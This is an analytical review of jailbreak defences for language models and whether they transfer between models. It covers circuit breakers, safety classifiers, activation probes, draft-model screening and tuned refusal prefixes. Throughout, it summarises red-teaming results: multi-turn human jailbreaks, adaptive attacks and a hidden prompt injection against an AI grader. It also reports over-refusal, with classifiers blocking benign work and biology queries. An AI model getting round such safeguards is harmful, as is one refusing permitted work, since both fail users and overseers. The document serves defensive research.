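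Wertheizer and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, and a different training run might have done better, but others had the same problem with gibberish. Rando and colleagues had to exclude it when they counted successful attacks, and professional red-teamers who worked on a circuit-breaker model for another study complained about it. One reported that a general question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once the answer mentioned disease. Zou and colleagues probably saw less of it because they measured refusals on ordinary conversations, which rarely come close to a dangerous topic.

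The rival defence, AnchorRep, also changes how a model represents harmful requests, but it does so by making the relationships among those representations less like those in a different model. It cut the success rate of transferred suffixes to 1.1% or less on five models, without causing them to produce gibberish. Many of the models' answers to harmful requests were fluent but empty, for example describing devices that don't exist. AnchorRep was much less effective against a branching search run directly on Llama 3, which still succeeded 42% of the time, down from 50% without the defence.

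### Stronger attackers

A test of transferred suffixes is weak evidence of how the defence holds against an attacker who studies it. Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) published the first serious challenge, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They repeated one of the original tests, in which the attacker changes the numbers that represent words inside the model. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3. Schwinn and Geisler used a stronger version of the attack and allowed up to 20 answers for each request, which raised both rates to 100%. The attack was equally successful on several models without circuit breakers, so the defence seems to offer no lasting protection against it. The attack requires a copy of the model's weights, so users of a closed model, who can send only ordinary input, can't carry it out.

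People who could only chat with the models also did well. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each person had 30 minutes per request. "Any automated attack" is the share of requests for which at least one of six automated methods succeeded.

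| Defence | Any automated attack | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Cygnet | 0.0% (three methods, from the original paper) | 70.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| Refusal training that continues into the answer | 68.3% | 87.9% |

Circuit breakers did best against human red-teamers, but they still failed on half the requests, and a successful attack took 14 minutes on average. Cygnet did better than plain circuit breakers in automated tests but worse against the red-teamers. The red-teamers didn't attack an undefended Llama 3, so the study can't show how much any of the defences helped.

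More than 90% of the successful attacks took several turns of conversation. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, but real users can keep talking. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They studied an attack that approaches its goal gradually and found that models often represent the resulting harmful answers as more benign than harmful, especially as the conversation gets longer. A circuit breaker trained to divert activity typical of harmful text then has little to respond to.

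This is a problem for the central argument for circuit breakers. If the activity behind a harmful answer changes with the conversation leading up to it, a developer would have to cover both the harmful outputs and the contexts in which they can appear, and the list of contexts is as open-ended as the list of attacks.

Automated attacks have improved as well. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against several kinds of adaptive attack, both automated and human. Against circuit breakers, they used reinforcement learning and reached an attack success rate of 100% on *HarmBench*. They attribute the failure to training on too narrow a set of attacks. That doesn't fit the method as Zou and colleagues describe it, because the training used harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues' explanation seems more plausible, though it concerns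 a different kind of attack.

All of these attackers worked on the defended model itself, so their results show that effective jailbreaks exist, but not that an attacker would find them by working on another model. Li and colleagues found that several tactics worked against all four defences, which suggests that some jailbreaks would carry over. But one tactic that red-teamers relied on against two of the models almost never worked on a third. None of these studies tested successful conversations or adapted prompts from one model, unchanged, on a model with circuit breakers, which would be the most useful next experiment.

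### Moving the recipe and moving the protection

A developer can apply the circuit-breaker recipe to a new model by collecting the two sets of text, choosing the layers and settings, and training again. Researchers have done this on Mistral, Llama 3, Chameleon and others, with varying settings and results. Zou and colleagues set α twice as high for Llama 3 as for Mistral, and only Llama 3 needed the extra refusals.

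Moving the protection itself would mean adding the trained change from one model to another. Unrelated models have different internal coordinates, so the change would first have to be translated.

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested this with a simpler safeguard. They looked for a direction in a model's internal activity associated with harmful tool calls, such as an instruction to filter out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. Subtracting that direction while the model runs should make such calls less likely. Unlike a circuit breaker, this leaves the weights unchanged.

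To move a direction from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family, they gave both models the same harmless inputs and fitted a linear map, **W**, that predicts the larger model's activity from the smaller one's:

**a**<sub>large</sub> ≈ **W** **a**<sub>small</sub> + **b**

They then passed the smaller model's direction, **d**, through the map and scaled the result to length 1:

**d**<sub>large</sub> = **W** **d**<sub>small</sub> / ‖**W** **d**<sub>small</sub>‖

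Subtracting the direction translated from Llama 3.1 8B to the 70B version lowered the rate of harmful tool calls by 35 percentage points, and subtracting the one translated from Ministral 8B to 14B lowered it by 8 points. Performance on ordinary tool use changed by less than 3 points. The researchers chose no protective setting for a third pair, from the Qwen family, because the models had made no harmful calls in the development tests.

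So a safety-related change can still work after translation to another model, but the evidence is thin. The estimate for the large Llama model ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which language model judged the answers, and no people checked them. Bonás and colleagues also tried adding directions, which makes harmful calls more likely. On the large Llama model, a direction built from shuffled labels had a bigger effect than the translated one (47 points versus 28). Random directions had almost no effect. The map may therefore transfer something broader than information about which actions are harmful.

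Fitting the map requires access to the larger model's internal activity, and the researchers used that model's behaviour on harmful requests to decide how strongly to apply the direction. Anyone with that access, and permission to change the model, could train a circuit breaker on it directly. Translation might still save work when harmful examples are scarce or the larger model is expensive to train, but it can't protect a model whose developer doesn't cooperate. *PRISM* tested only models from the same family, and a circuit breaker would be harder to translate than a single direction because it changes weights across many layers.

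### Unprotected models and open weights

Circuit breakers in one model don't benefit users of a competitor's closed model, and only that model's developer can add them to it. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can add them itself with a short training run, as long as it also checks whether the model answers harmless requests near dangerous topics with gibberish.

Circuit breakers do much less to stop someone from misusing an open-weight model on their own computer. The original Llama 3 and Mistral weights are public, so they have no reason to download the protected versions. A developer could release a new model only with circuit breakers already in its weights, but anyone who downloaded the model could still use Schwinn and Geisler's attack. They could also try to train the protection away. Adding it took only 150 training steps, so removing it may not take many either,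 though the evaluations described here didn't measure this.

Publishing a model protected by circuit breakers may also help people attack closed models that use them, because attackers could develop jailbreaks on the published one. The *MixAT* experiments gave weak evidence that, for another defence, attacks work better when they are developed on a model with the same defence as the target. If the same is true of circuit breakers, tests that use attacks developed on undefended models, including Wertheizer and colleagues', would make circuit breakers look safer than they are.

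## Can a safety classifier protect a model it was not built for?

A safety classifier usually reads only text, so it could screen conversations with any model, including a competitor's. Duan (2026) notes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that this makes text classifiers easier to reuse than monitors that read a model's internal activity. Adding a circuit breaker, by contrast, requires the ability to retrain the model.

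Most recent classifiers are language models fine-tuned to score how likely a request (for an input classifier) or an answer (for an output classifier) is to be harmful. The system blocks any exchange whose score reaches a threshold set by the developer. This works without information about which model wrote the answer, and instructions for making a poison are equally dangerous whichever model wrote them, but a classifier's accuracy can change a good deal from one model to another.

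### Answers written by different models

The most direct evidence comes from Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested open classifiers on answers written by ten chatbots and measured accuracy with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100% on both.

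| Classifier | Lowest F1 (chatbot that wrote the answers) | Highest F1 (chatbot that wrote the answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.4% (Llama 2) | 74.6% (Koala) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 70.0% (OpenChat) | 88.9% (Qwen) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0% (Llama 2) | 91.2% (Starling) |
| MD-Judge | 55.6% (Llama 2) | 92.6% (Zephyr) |
| *HarmBench* classifier built on Mistral | 80.0% (Llama 2) | 100.0% (Qwen) |

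Some of this variation may come from how often the chatbots gave harmful answers rather than how they write. Llama 2 had strict safety training, and if it gave few harmful answers, a handful of classifier mistakes would lower F1 sharply. But Llama Guard 3's F1 still ranges from 73.8% to 91.2% on the other nine chatbots. Liu and colleagues found that classifiers trained on answers from several models generalised better, so developers can probably make a classifier more portable this way.

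### Requests that the classifier can't read

A classifier has to check every request, so developers usually make it much smaller than the model it protects. The larger model may then decode a disguised request that the classifier can't, and may answer in a form that the classifier can't decode either. A classifier that protects one model well could therefore fail to protect a more capable one.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained classifiers from five sizes of Claude model on the same data and found that the larger ones detected more jailbreaks. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks.

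Filters have theoretical limits too. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, attackers can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. They also describe a setting in which filtering the model's answers would take an impractical amount of computation. They conclude that filters with no access to a model's internals can't guarantee safety.

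This proof shows that such models exist, but not that any commercial model is one of them. A filter without a guarantee could still stop nearly every real attack. Consistent with this, *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) found that stronger filters reduced harmful outputs in several model families but never eliminated them.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

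Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic start from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the classifier should allow and block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these, combine them with known jailbreak techniques, and add ordinary harmless text to limit false alarms. They can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new data.

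The training method doesn't depend on which model the classifier guards. But the synthetic answers probably come from Anthropic's models, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a classifier trained on them might be less accurate on answers from another developer's models.

After each token (a word or part of one), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer once this estimate passes the threshold. Users therefore don't have to wait for a check of the full text.

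Anthropic tested a prototype through a bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half as much relevant detail as a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on more than six. Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak "universal" only if it works on the vast majority of questions, though those nine would count if most questions were enough. Many of the best reports seem to have exploited the scoring, for instance with very long answers, and no report answered more than five questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

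The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. A later version refused 0.38 percentage points more than Claude did without classifiers, and added 23.7% to computing costs. On jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training, it cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. But these attacks were static, and the bounty participants never attacked this version. So the evidence that classifiers resist human attackers comes from a different system than the evidence that they add few refusals.

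The later version shows some portability, since its classifiers were built on Claude 3.5 Haiku but guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the same company made both models and set the thresholds for this combination.

### A successor tied to its model

The 2025 output classifier judged an answer without seeing the user's request, so it could miss a harmful answer whose meaning depended on that request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the request and answer together, then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed. In the table, an attack succeeded if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

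| System | Guarded model | Successful attacks | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
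| A probe, then a classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The savings are impressive, but so few attacks succeeded that chance could explain the difference in robustness between any two of these systems. In about 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got the last system to answer all eight questions.

The systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because most of the protection comes from the classifiers. Earlier results support their view. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, safety training lowered the attack success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. But they didn't run the same classifier on two models, so its portability is still an assumption.

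The last system would be much harder to move, because it reads the guarded model's internal activity. Its first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that calculates

*p* = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*)

where **a** is the activity in all of the guarded model's layers, **w** and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability. The probe costs almost nothing to run, because the model has already computed **a** in order to write its answer. It checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, before their conversion to probabilities:

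*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

More than half the weight therefore goes to a measurement that makes sense only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On an unrelated model, the same **w** would multiply activity arranged in different coordinates, and the result would probably be meaningless. Keeping the text classifier wouldn't be enough, because it would receive only the exchanges that the faulty probe sent it. The new model would need its own probe, which only someone with access to its internals could train.

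Removing the probe would also have a drawback. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, an earlier probe's predictions matched a text classifier's less closely than two text classifiers' predictions matched each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. The probe is the least portable part of the system, but it seems to be valuable partly because it responds to different signals than text classifiers do.

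The automated attack in UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* defeated leading classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. UK AISI recommends that developers also monitor patterns across many requests.

### Probes and thresholds after a model changes

Even an update to the same model can disrupt a probe. Duan trained probes on two open models, updated the models, and retested the unchanged probes. A large loss of accuracy was defined as a drop of at least 0.05 in AUROC, which here is the chance that a probe scores a harmful example higher than a harmless one. Storing the weights at lower precision caused a large loss in only 1.9% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method.

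Duan tried a simple correction that maps the updated model's activity back to the old coordinates without any new labels. It repaired all 111 damaged cases tried, by a lenient standard that required recovering only half the lost AUROC. The correction needs the activity of both versions on the same inputs, so a company couldn't use it to fit a probe to a competitor's closed model.

A probe can also keep its AUROC and still become unreliable, because its threshold no longer fits. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the share that a threshold *T* wrongly flags is

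false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ((*T* − μ) / *s*)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With μ = 0, *s* = 1 and *T* = 2.33, the rate is 1%. If an update raises every score by 1, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones exactly as often as before, but the false-alarm rate jumps to about 9%.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found changes of this kind in real models. They set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate and compared the rate before and after an update in 18 cases. The rate at least doubled in ten, reaching 15.12% in the worst. Eight of those ten involved training a raw model to follow instructions, which is a bigger change than most updates.

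The most dangerous result was in the opposite direction, between two versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chatbot. False alarms almost disappeared, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC barely changed in any of the 18 comparisons, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed the problem. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase.

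A text classifier avoids part of this problem, since it gives the same text the same score whichever model wrote it. But a new product may bring different users and text. Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds to block as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false alarms within set limits on two public datasets. Even so, false alarms increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. A company that moved the classifier to a product for chemists would probably need to choose new thresholds.

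A classifier's confidence scores may be a poor guide to where to set its threshold. Liu and colleagues found that a classifier called WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on a set of jailbreak prompts, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 35 percentage points on average. A developer using it with another model couldn't treat a score of 90% as a 90% chance of harm.

### The safety margin around Claude Fable 5

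Some thresholds depend on what the guarded model can do. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as building ransomware
- high-risk uses that security professionals also need, such as developing exploits
- low-risk uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
- benign uses, such as debugging

On Claude Fable 5, the classifiers are meant to block everything in the top two categories. Because of the safety margin, they also block much of the low-risk category and some benign work.

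According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), setting a classifier's boundary well inside harmless territory also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the boundary, so the attacker gets help with something that isn't dangerous. A universal jailbreak could still cross the whole margin between the boundary and dangerous requests.

What a classifier should block depends on the model it protects. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but doesn't object in principle to its finding ones those models can also find. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable Opus model usually answers instead, so the same request can be too risky for one model and acceptable for another. Using Fable 5's classifier settings on a much weaker model would block a lot of useful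 work for little benefit, and using a weaker model's settings on Fable 5 could leave it underprotected.

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). But they affected some users much more. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 93.18% to 55.56%, dropping it from second place to 94th.

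Biologists were especially affected because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the change cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

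Before Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July 2026, Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier that blocks one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### Small models as an early warning

Cai and colleagues propose a safeguard that relies on the transfer of jailbreaks. It first gives each prompt to a tiny "draft" model, which writes several answers that the user never sees. Llama Guard 2 then checks each draft together with the prompt, and the system blocks the prompt if

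(1/*b*) Σ ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> > τ

where *b* is the number of drafts, ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if draft *i* is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and τ is the threshold. In the main tests, *b* was 20 and τ was 0.15, so four unsafe drafts were enough to block a prompt.

A jailbreak found on a large model often makes a small model produce something unsafe too, while harmless prompts almost never do. The jailbreak doesn't have to transfer reliably, because a prompt is still flagged when only a quarter of the small model's drafts are unsafe.

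The safeguard needs nothing from the guarded model, so it is unusually portable. The researchers tested the same two draft models, with 125 million and 135 million parameters, with versions of Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Phi-3 that were at least a hundred times larger. The better draft model missed 32% fewer jailbreaks on average than Llama Guard 2 did when it read only the prompt, and 17% fewer than when it read the guarded model's actual answer. Detection took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, whereas waiting for the full answer could take more than five minutes. All three approaches correctly allowed about 98% of harmless prompts.

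The safeguard was much weaker against some attacks than its average results suggest. It reduced missed attacks by 57% for optimised suffixes, but by only about 8% for AutoDAN, an evolutionary search that produces more natural-looking prompts. Up to 88% of the suffixes transferred to a draft model, while most transfer rates for AutoDAN were below 20%. AutoDAN prompts developed on Phi-3 hardly transferred when the draft model gave only one answer. Jailbreaks about fraud, illegal drugs and cyberbullying also transferred less often than those about hacking or violence. Llama 3 was the only guarded model for which the draft-model system consistently did better than checking the real answer.

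The 98% figure is weak evidence about over-refusal, because the harmless prompts came from general tests of writing, reasoning and knowledge rather than from requests that sound dangerous. Cai and colleagues' appendix also gives a rate of 95% at a looser threshold, although a looser threshold should let more harmless prompts through.

Draft models may also miss requests that only a more capable model can understand. Bisconti and colleagues suggested that the smallest GPT-5 and Claude models resisted harmful poems because they didn't understand them. That would make a chatbot safer, but a draft model that misunderstood a request would write harmless answers, and the prompt would go through to a larger model that might understand it.

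An attacker could also look for prompts that work on the guarded model but not on the draft model. Cai and colleagues expect this to be hard because the models divide text into tokens differently, but they didn't test it.

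## Can a defence tuned on one model be moved to another?

Defences made of text are the easiest to move. A developer can put a safety instruction, or an example of a refusal, before every user's prompt and copy the same words to any other model. Unlike moving a circuit breaker or a probe, this requires no access to the second model's weights or internal activity, but the words may not have the same effect on that model.

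Helm and colleagues tested this on 82 models from 24 providers. They found that a defence tuned on one model also protects others, especially those that behave similarly, but that it increases refusals of harmless requests about as much as it increases blocked attacks.

### Placing 82 models on a map

The researchers expected a defence to work best on models that behave like the one it was tuned on. To measure this likeness, they sent the same prompts to every model and used an embedding program to turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. The distance between models *i* and *j* is

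D<sub>ij</sub> = √( (1/*m*) Σ<sub>q</sub> ‖μ<sub>iq</sub> − μ<sub>jq</sub>‖² )

where *m* is the number of prompts and μ<sub>iq</sub> is model *i*'s average embedded answer to prompt *q*. A standard technique then places the models in a space with few dimensions while preserving these distances as well as possible, much as one could draw a map from a table of distances between cities.

This measure needs only a model's answers, so it works on closed models, unlike the similarity measure that Angell and colleagues used to predict whether attacks transfer, which needs the model's internal activity. A model's place on the map also helps predict how easily the model can be jailbroken, and harmless prompts were about as useful for this prediction as a typical category of harmful ones.

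### Choosing and moving a defence

The defence in this experiment is a single example of a harmful request and a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. Helm and colleagues collected 220 candidate examples, 20 for each of 11 kinds of harm, from real refusals by five models that resisted attacks well. They then tested every candidate on each of 23 development models against 99 attacks, and for each model kept the example that gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR).

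To protect a new target *t*, the *nearest-neighbour rule* uses the example chosen on whichever development model is closest to *t* on the map, written *d**(*t*). If Δ(*d*, *t*) is the drop in *t*'s ASR when it gets the example chosen on *d*, the *coverage* of a set of development models is the average drop over all *n* models when each gets the defence of its nearest neighbour:

coverage = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>t</sub> Δ(*d**(*t*), *t*)

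Suppose models A, B and C each answer two prompts, and the embedding gives one number per answer, producing (0, 0) for A, (8, 2) for B and (7, 1) for C. The distance from C is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5 to A and √((1 + 1)/2) = 1 to B. A developer has tested two defences on A and B and wants to protect C. The table gives invented attack success rates.

| Model | No defence | Defence 1 | Defence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
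| A | 60% | 20% | 35% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| C | 40% | 25% | 15% |

Defence 1 works best on A and defence 2 works best on B. C is closer to B, so it gets defence 2 under the rule, which lowers its ASR by 25 percentage points. Defence 1 would have lowered it by 15. A and B are their own nearest neighbours, and their ASRs fall by 40 points each, so coverage is (40 + 40 + 25)/3 = 35 points. If the developer had tuned only on B, every model would get defence 2 and coverage would be (25 + 40 + 25)/3 = 30 points, or 86% of the coverage with two development models.

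### What carried over

In the real experiment, Helm and colleagues gave each development model's example to 30 randomly chosen targets, then tested those targets with 550 attacks. They again scored the answers with both the list of refusal phrases and the language model judge.

| Measure | Phrase judge | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between distance and ASR reduction | −0.88 | −0.82 |
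| ASR reduction, example from the nearest model | 0.327 | 0.221 |
| ASR reduction, example from a model by the same provider | 0.286 | 0.212 |
| Benefit of all 23 development models that three recover | 93% | 99% |
| Harmless requests answered, before and after the defence | 0.73 → 0.41 | 0.68 → 0.47 |

Under both judges, protection declined as the distance between models increased. But these correlations use averages from ten groups of model pairs, which hide much of the variation between pairs. They also depend on the map used to measure distance. With a two-dimensional map, the correlation under the phrase judge was only −0.44, which could be due to chance.

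An example refusal tuned on the nearest model protected better than one tuned on another model by the same provider, by 4.1 percentage points under the phrase judge and 0.9 under the language-model judge. Both differences were statistically significant, but few developers would notice the smaller one. Under the phrase judge, an example tuned on a same-provider model did no better than one tuned on a random development model, and neither clearly beat an untuned example drawn at random. So most of the protection seems to come from including any example refusal, while tuning and the choice of source model add a little.

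The result for three development models has a similar explanation. It is based on the 15 targets that received every development model's example, and using a single example for all of them did as well as the nearest-neighbour rule (a reduction of 0.282 against 0.276 under the phrase judge, and 0.150 for both under the other judge). Helm and colleagues identified that example only afterwards, from its results on the targets. A developer might find it in advance by choosing the example with the best average across several development models, though the experiment didn't test this. The 82 models are also less varied than they might appear, because 67 of them fall into one large cluster.

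I think this is fairly good evidence that developers can move example refusals between models, but weak evidence that they need a map to do so.

### What the protection cost

The defence also made the development models refuse many harmless requests that they had previously answered, as the last row of the table shows. These requests resembled harmful ones in form or style. On attacks that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, the fall in harmful answers minus the fall in answers to harmless requests was +0.02 under the phrase judge and −0.02 under the language-model judge. The two effects therefore roughly cancel, though this comparison covered only 11 models.

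Choosing the nearest model didn't reduce over-refusal, which was about the same whichever model the example came from. Moving a defence to another model may therefore make that model generally more reluctant to answer without making it much better at telling attacks from ordinary requests. A developer could get a similar result by making any model more cautious.

Several other limits apply:

- Helm and colleagues tested one kind of defence, from one pool of 220 examples. Their results don't carry over to circuit breakers, or to classifiers, which have their own difficulties with new models.
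- The attacks were single messages. Each was the last turn of a longer conversation, sent without the turns that had prepared the way for it.
- The attacks were static.
- The collection didn't include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the models that resisted best in Timm and colleagues' tests.

Defences that rely on fixed examples have particular trouble with new attacks. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025), example refusals failed to protect against a jailbreak they didn't cover, and the researchers proposed retrieving new examples as attacks appear.

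A product's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, can also change the effect. The main experiment used models without one. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), adding examples strengthened safety prompts that give the model a role by up to 4.3%, but weakened prompts that describe a task by up to 21.2%. Helm and colleagues got better results when they gave one small Gemma model 100 different system prompts. Examples tuned on some of these versions beat random examples on 91% of the others.

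### A tuned prefix with much larger gains

A 2024 method called Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) produced far more impressive numbers. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, applied the idea of adversarial training to a short piece of text instead of the model's weights. A program alternates between improving an attack suffix and improving a defensive prefix of 15 tokens. It chooses the prefix to minimise

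α · L(helpful answer to a harmless question) + (1 − α) · L(refusal of an attack)

where L is low when the model is likely to give the stated answer, and α sets how much weight usefulness gets. The result is an unreadable string that a developer adds to every prompt.

A prefix tuned on Llama 3 8B cut the success rate of optimised suffixes on Vicuna 7B from 92% to 2%. Mo and colleagues tried three attacks on every pairing of four open models, and the prefixes lowered the attack success rate each time. Prefixes worked best on the model they were tuned on and transferred particularly well between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Both findings fit Helm and colleagues' result that protection declines with distance between models.

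Mo and colleagues tuned a prefix on two Vicuna models and found that it also protected closed models. With the prefix, none of five attacks succeeded more than 5% of the time on GPT-3.5 or 2% on GPT-4. Without it, the highest success rates were 92% and 34%. On GPT-3.5, a fixed example refusal was less effective against most of these attacks and lowered the score on a conversation test from 8.39 to 5.61 out of 10, while the tuned prefix lowered it only to 8.06. This suggests that a tuned prefix reduces usefulness less than the kind of defence Helm and colleagues studied. But Mo and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is where over-refusal usually appears.

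### Why the two results differ so much

A fall from 92% to 2% is nearly three times the average reduction that Helm and colleagues found, but the two aren't directly comparable. The 92% comes from one type of attack on one poorly defended model, whereas Helm and colleagues averaged over many attacks and targets. Across 79 undefended models, the average ASR was 51% under the phrase judge and 23% under the language-model judge, and a model that starts at 23% can't fall by 90 points.

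PAT also had an advantage against suffixes because it was trained against the same kind. The attack was familiar but the model was new, which is also the case where adversarial training does best. In addition, the program could change the prefix token by token, while Helm and colleagues could only choose from 220 ready-made refusals.

The scoring may also have made the defence look stronger. For suffix attacks, Mo and colleagues counted any answer that contained a phrase from a short list as a refusal. The list included "Hello" and "It seems", which could easily appear in a harmful answer. For attacks that rewrite the request, they counted an attack as successful only if a judge model scored the answer 10 out of 10, so a fairly harmful answer that scored 9 counted as a failure.

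Results from a closely related method show how much such choices matter. Zhou, Li and Wang tuned a 20-token defensive suffix on Llama 2 7B and used it unchanged on other models (*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, 2024). They tested it on two benchmarks, both of which include an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request.

| Target | Rewriting attack, JailbreakBench | Rewriting attack, *HarmBench* |
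|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 82% → 16% | 50.3% → 32.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 36.3% → 29.4% |
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 33.8% → 31.2% |

Against the same type of attack on GPT-4, the suffix's gain was 44 points on JailbreakBench but less than 3 on *HarmBench*. Averaged over six attacks on *HarmBench*, the gain on GPT-4 was 3.5 points. The two benchmarks use different harmful requests and different judges, and the results don't show which caused the difference. Zhou and colleagues had tuned the suffix on attacks from JailbreakBench, so the gains were larger on the more familiar test. Judging by the JailbreakBench results alone, the suffix's effect would seem to depend very little on the model.

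### Attackers who know about the defence

Mo and colleagues also let attackers adapt to the prefix on the two models it was tuned on. Success rates rose from 1–5% to 18–37% on Vicuna, and from at most 2% to 9–15% on Llama 2. Every attack still did better without the prefix, but the prefix helped much less than it had against attacks that had not adapted to it.

Zhou and colleagues tested a defensive suffix against adaptive attacks after moving it to another model. On Vicuna, adapting the attacks raised the success rate from 16% to 20% for the rewriting attack and from 0% to 1% for optimised attack suffixes. Nasr and colleagues later undermined this apparently strong evidence that the protection would last. They attacked the same method with more computing power and better search, and two different techniques succeeded 96% and 98% of the time. They saw no measurable difference between the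 attacks that worked against such prompt defences and those that worked without them.

PAT wasn't among the 12 defences in that study, so its resistance to attackers of this strength is unknown. I expect it would do badly, because it is similar to the defence that failed.

### The same words can help one model and harm another

A defence can also fail on some models even when its average result is good. In *AEGIS* (2025), researchers tuned a prompt that asks a model to detect instructions that students hid in their assignments to trick an automated grader. The table shows the share of these assignments that the prompt detected when the researchers moved it from GPT-4.1 mini to other models.

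| Model | Starting prompt | Prompt tuned on GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (source) | 8% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 39% |

The prompt tuned on GPT-4.1 mini worked much better on one of Google's models than on a smaller OpenAI model. This supports Helm and colleagues' finding that a shared provider is a poor guide to transfer, and it suggests that the target must also be capable enough to follow the prompt. Repeating the tuning on the target worked better than moving the prompt. After four rounds, Flash-Lite detected 89% of the assignments with its own tuned prompt, compared with 21% with the prompt from GPT-4.1 mini.

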